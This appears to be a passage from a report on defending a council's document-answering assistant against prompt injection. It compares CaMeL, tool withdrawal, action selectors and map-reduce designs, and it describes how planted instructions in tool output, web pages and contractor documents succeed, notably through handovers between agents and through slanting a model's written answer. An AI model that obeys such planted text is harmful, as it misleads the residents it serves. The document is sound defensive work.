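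Debenedetti and others tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which simulates work with email, banking, chat and travel booking and plants instructions in the tools' output. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) cite a task completion rate of 67%. The revised CaMeL paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo.

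Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) divided the AgentDojo tools among several agents that pass work to one another, and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The older models benefited most, with the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 falling from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the choice of attacks. On the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time.

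All the attacks that still worked with CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. The first agent treated a web page as data, but put a summary of it into a written request to the next agent, which took the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending requests and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded. If the council's parking assistant handed work to a second assistant that sends emails, it would need the same separation.

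The privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return, which makes some tasks harder. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Operators also have to write and maintain the rules. Users may start to approve everything without reading it if the rules require their approval frequently.

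A simpler protection is to withdraw tools before the model reads outside text. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys an outsider's instructions. He calls the agent secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the imaginary version. Using proof-checking software, he showed that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the system has permanently withdrawn every tool an injected command could use. The proof assumes that each injection makes only one tool call and that the attacker can't observe timing. Withdrawing the tools one step later can let data escape. The council would have to count displaying outside links as a tool, since data could leave Copilot that way in EchoLeak. The standard doesn't measure usefulness, so a system that blocked every tool would pass.

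### When the answer is the target

CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the movement of data, but not the content of the text that the quarantined model writes. In the example of the closed bays, the firm's document could still make that model add a sentence recommending the firm's car park. The program would send the sentence to the right resident without breaking any rule. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

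This limitation matters more for the council's original service, which has no tools. Its plan is the same for every question: search the documents, have a model read the passages and show the answer. Fixing that plan in advance gives almost no protection, because the attacker has no reason to change it. He only wants to influence the quarantined model's answer, which goes straight to the resident.

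Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose a second check that scans the output for commands, suspicious links and contradictions with the task. This check could stop a summary that repeats a planted command to forward a file. It would probably pass "The most convenient place to park is the car park on Mill Road", because that is a normal answer to a question about parking. A check against the passages would also pass that answer if the firm's document makes the same claim.

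### Letting the model only name passages

The council can limit the damage much further by not letting the model write anything that residents see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an *action selector*, a model that responds to a request by choosing an action from a fixed list and never receives the action's output. Their example is a customer service bot limited to actions such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order or directing her to the password settings.

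The council's model must read the passages to choose among them, but its output can be just as narrow. It returns the reference of a passage or the word "none", and code prints the stored text, as in quoting by reference. The code must reject every other output. If the search returns five passages, there are six possible results when the model may name only one passage, and 32 when it may name any combination. A free answer of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰ possible versions. Staff could read all six results for a test question and decide whether any would harm a resident, but they could not check every possible free answer.

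An injected instruction can still make the model choose the wrong passage or return "none", but it can't make the model invent a rule about the high street, insult the mayor or add a recommendation to the council's own notice. The same limit applies to instructions that a resident types into the question box. Even if the model learned the old fee of 30 pounds in training, the resident can't get it unless a retrieved passage contains it. If the model chooses the passage with the planted instruction, the code prints the whole passage, including the instruction, so residents and staff may notice it.

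Restricting the form of the output is a weaker defence if the model still supplies the content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest, for example, using code to check that a model reading an untrusted document returns only a number. This prevents the model from passing on a command, but it can still return any number, such as 60 pounds for the permit fee. A model that may only name passages can't produce that figure unless one of the passages contains it.

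The firm could still benefit if the model names its document and leaves out the council's page about the free bays. The council can make this harder by running the model separately on each passage and having it answer only yes or no to whether the passage is relevant. Code then displays every passage that gets a yes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern *map-reduce*, and it isolates passages in the same way as RobustRAG. The firm's instruction can now affect only the answer for its own passage, because the model never sees that instruction while judging the page about the free bays.

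| Design | What the firm's instruction could do to an answer about parking |
|---|---|
| One model reads all the passages and writes the answer | Add claims, slant the wording or leave out the free bays |
| CaMeL, with a quarantined model writing the answer | The same, but it can't add actions to the plan |
| One model reads all the passages and may only name them | Select the firm's passage and leave out the free bays |
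| A separate run judges each passage, and code prints the relevant ones | Get the firm's own passage displayed |

In the last design, the firm gains only what it could get by writing a page relevant to parking. The council still needs the provenance record, because whether that page may appear depends on who approved it and for which subjects. The code will print the page exactly as the firm wrote it, even if it is false or works as an advertisement.

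Without a written answer, a resident who asks which permit is cheapest for a carer who visits twice a week gets two or three notices and has to compare them herself. The council could let the model write an explanation beside the printed notices, but an injected instruction could then influence that explanation. It could instead allow free text only when all the retrieved passages come from its own departments, and print the passages when any come from a contractor. The restriction would then apply only where an outsider's text could influence the answer, though a member of staff could still plant an instruction in a departmental document.
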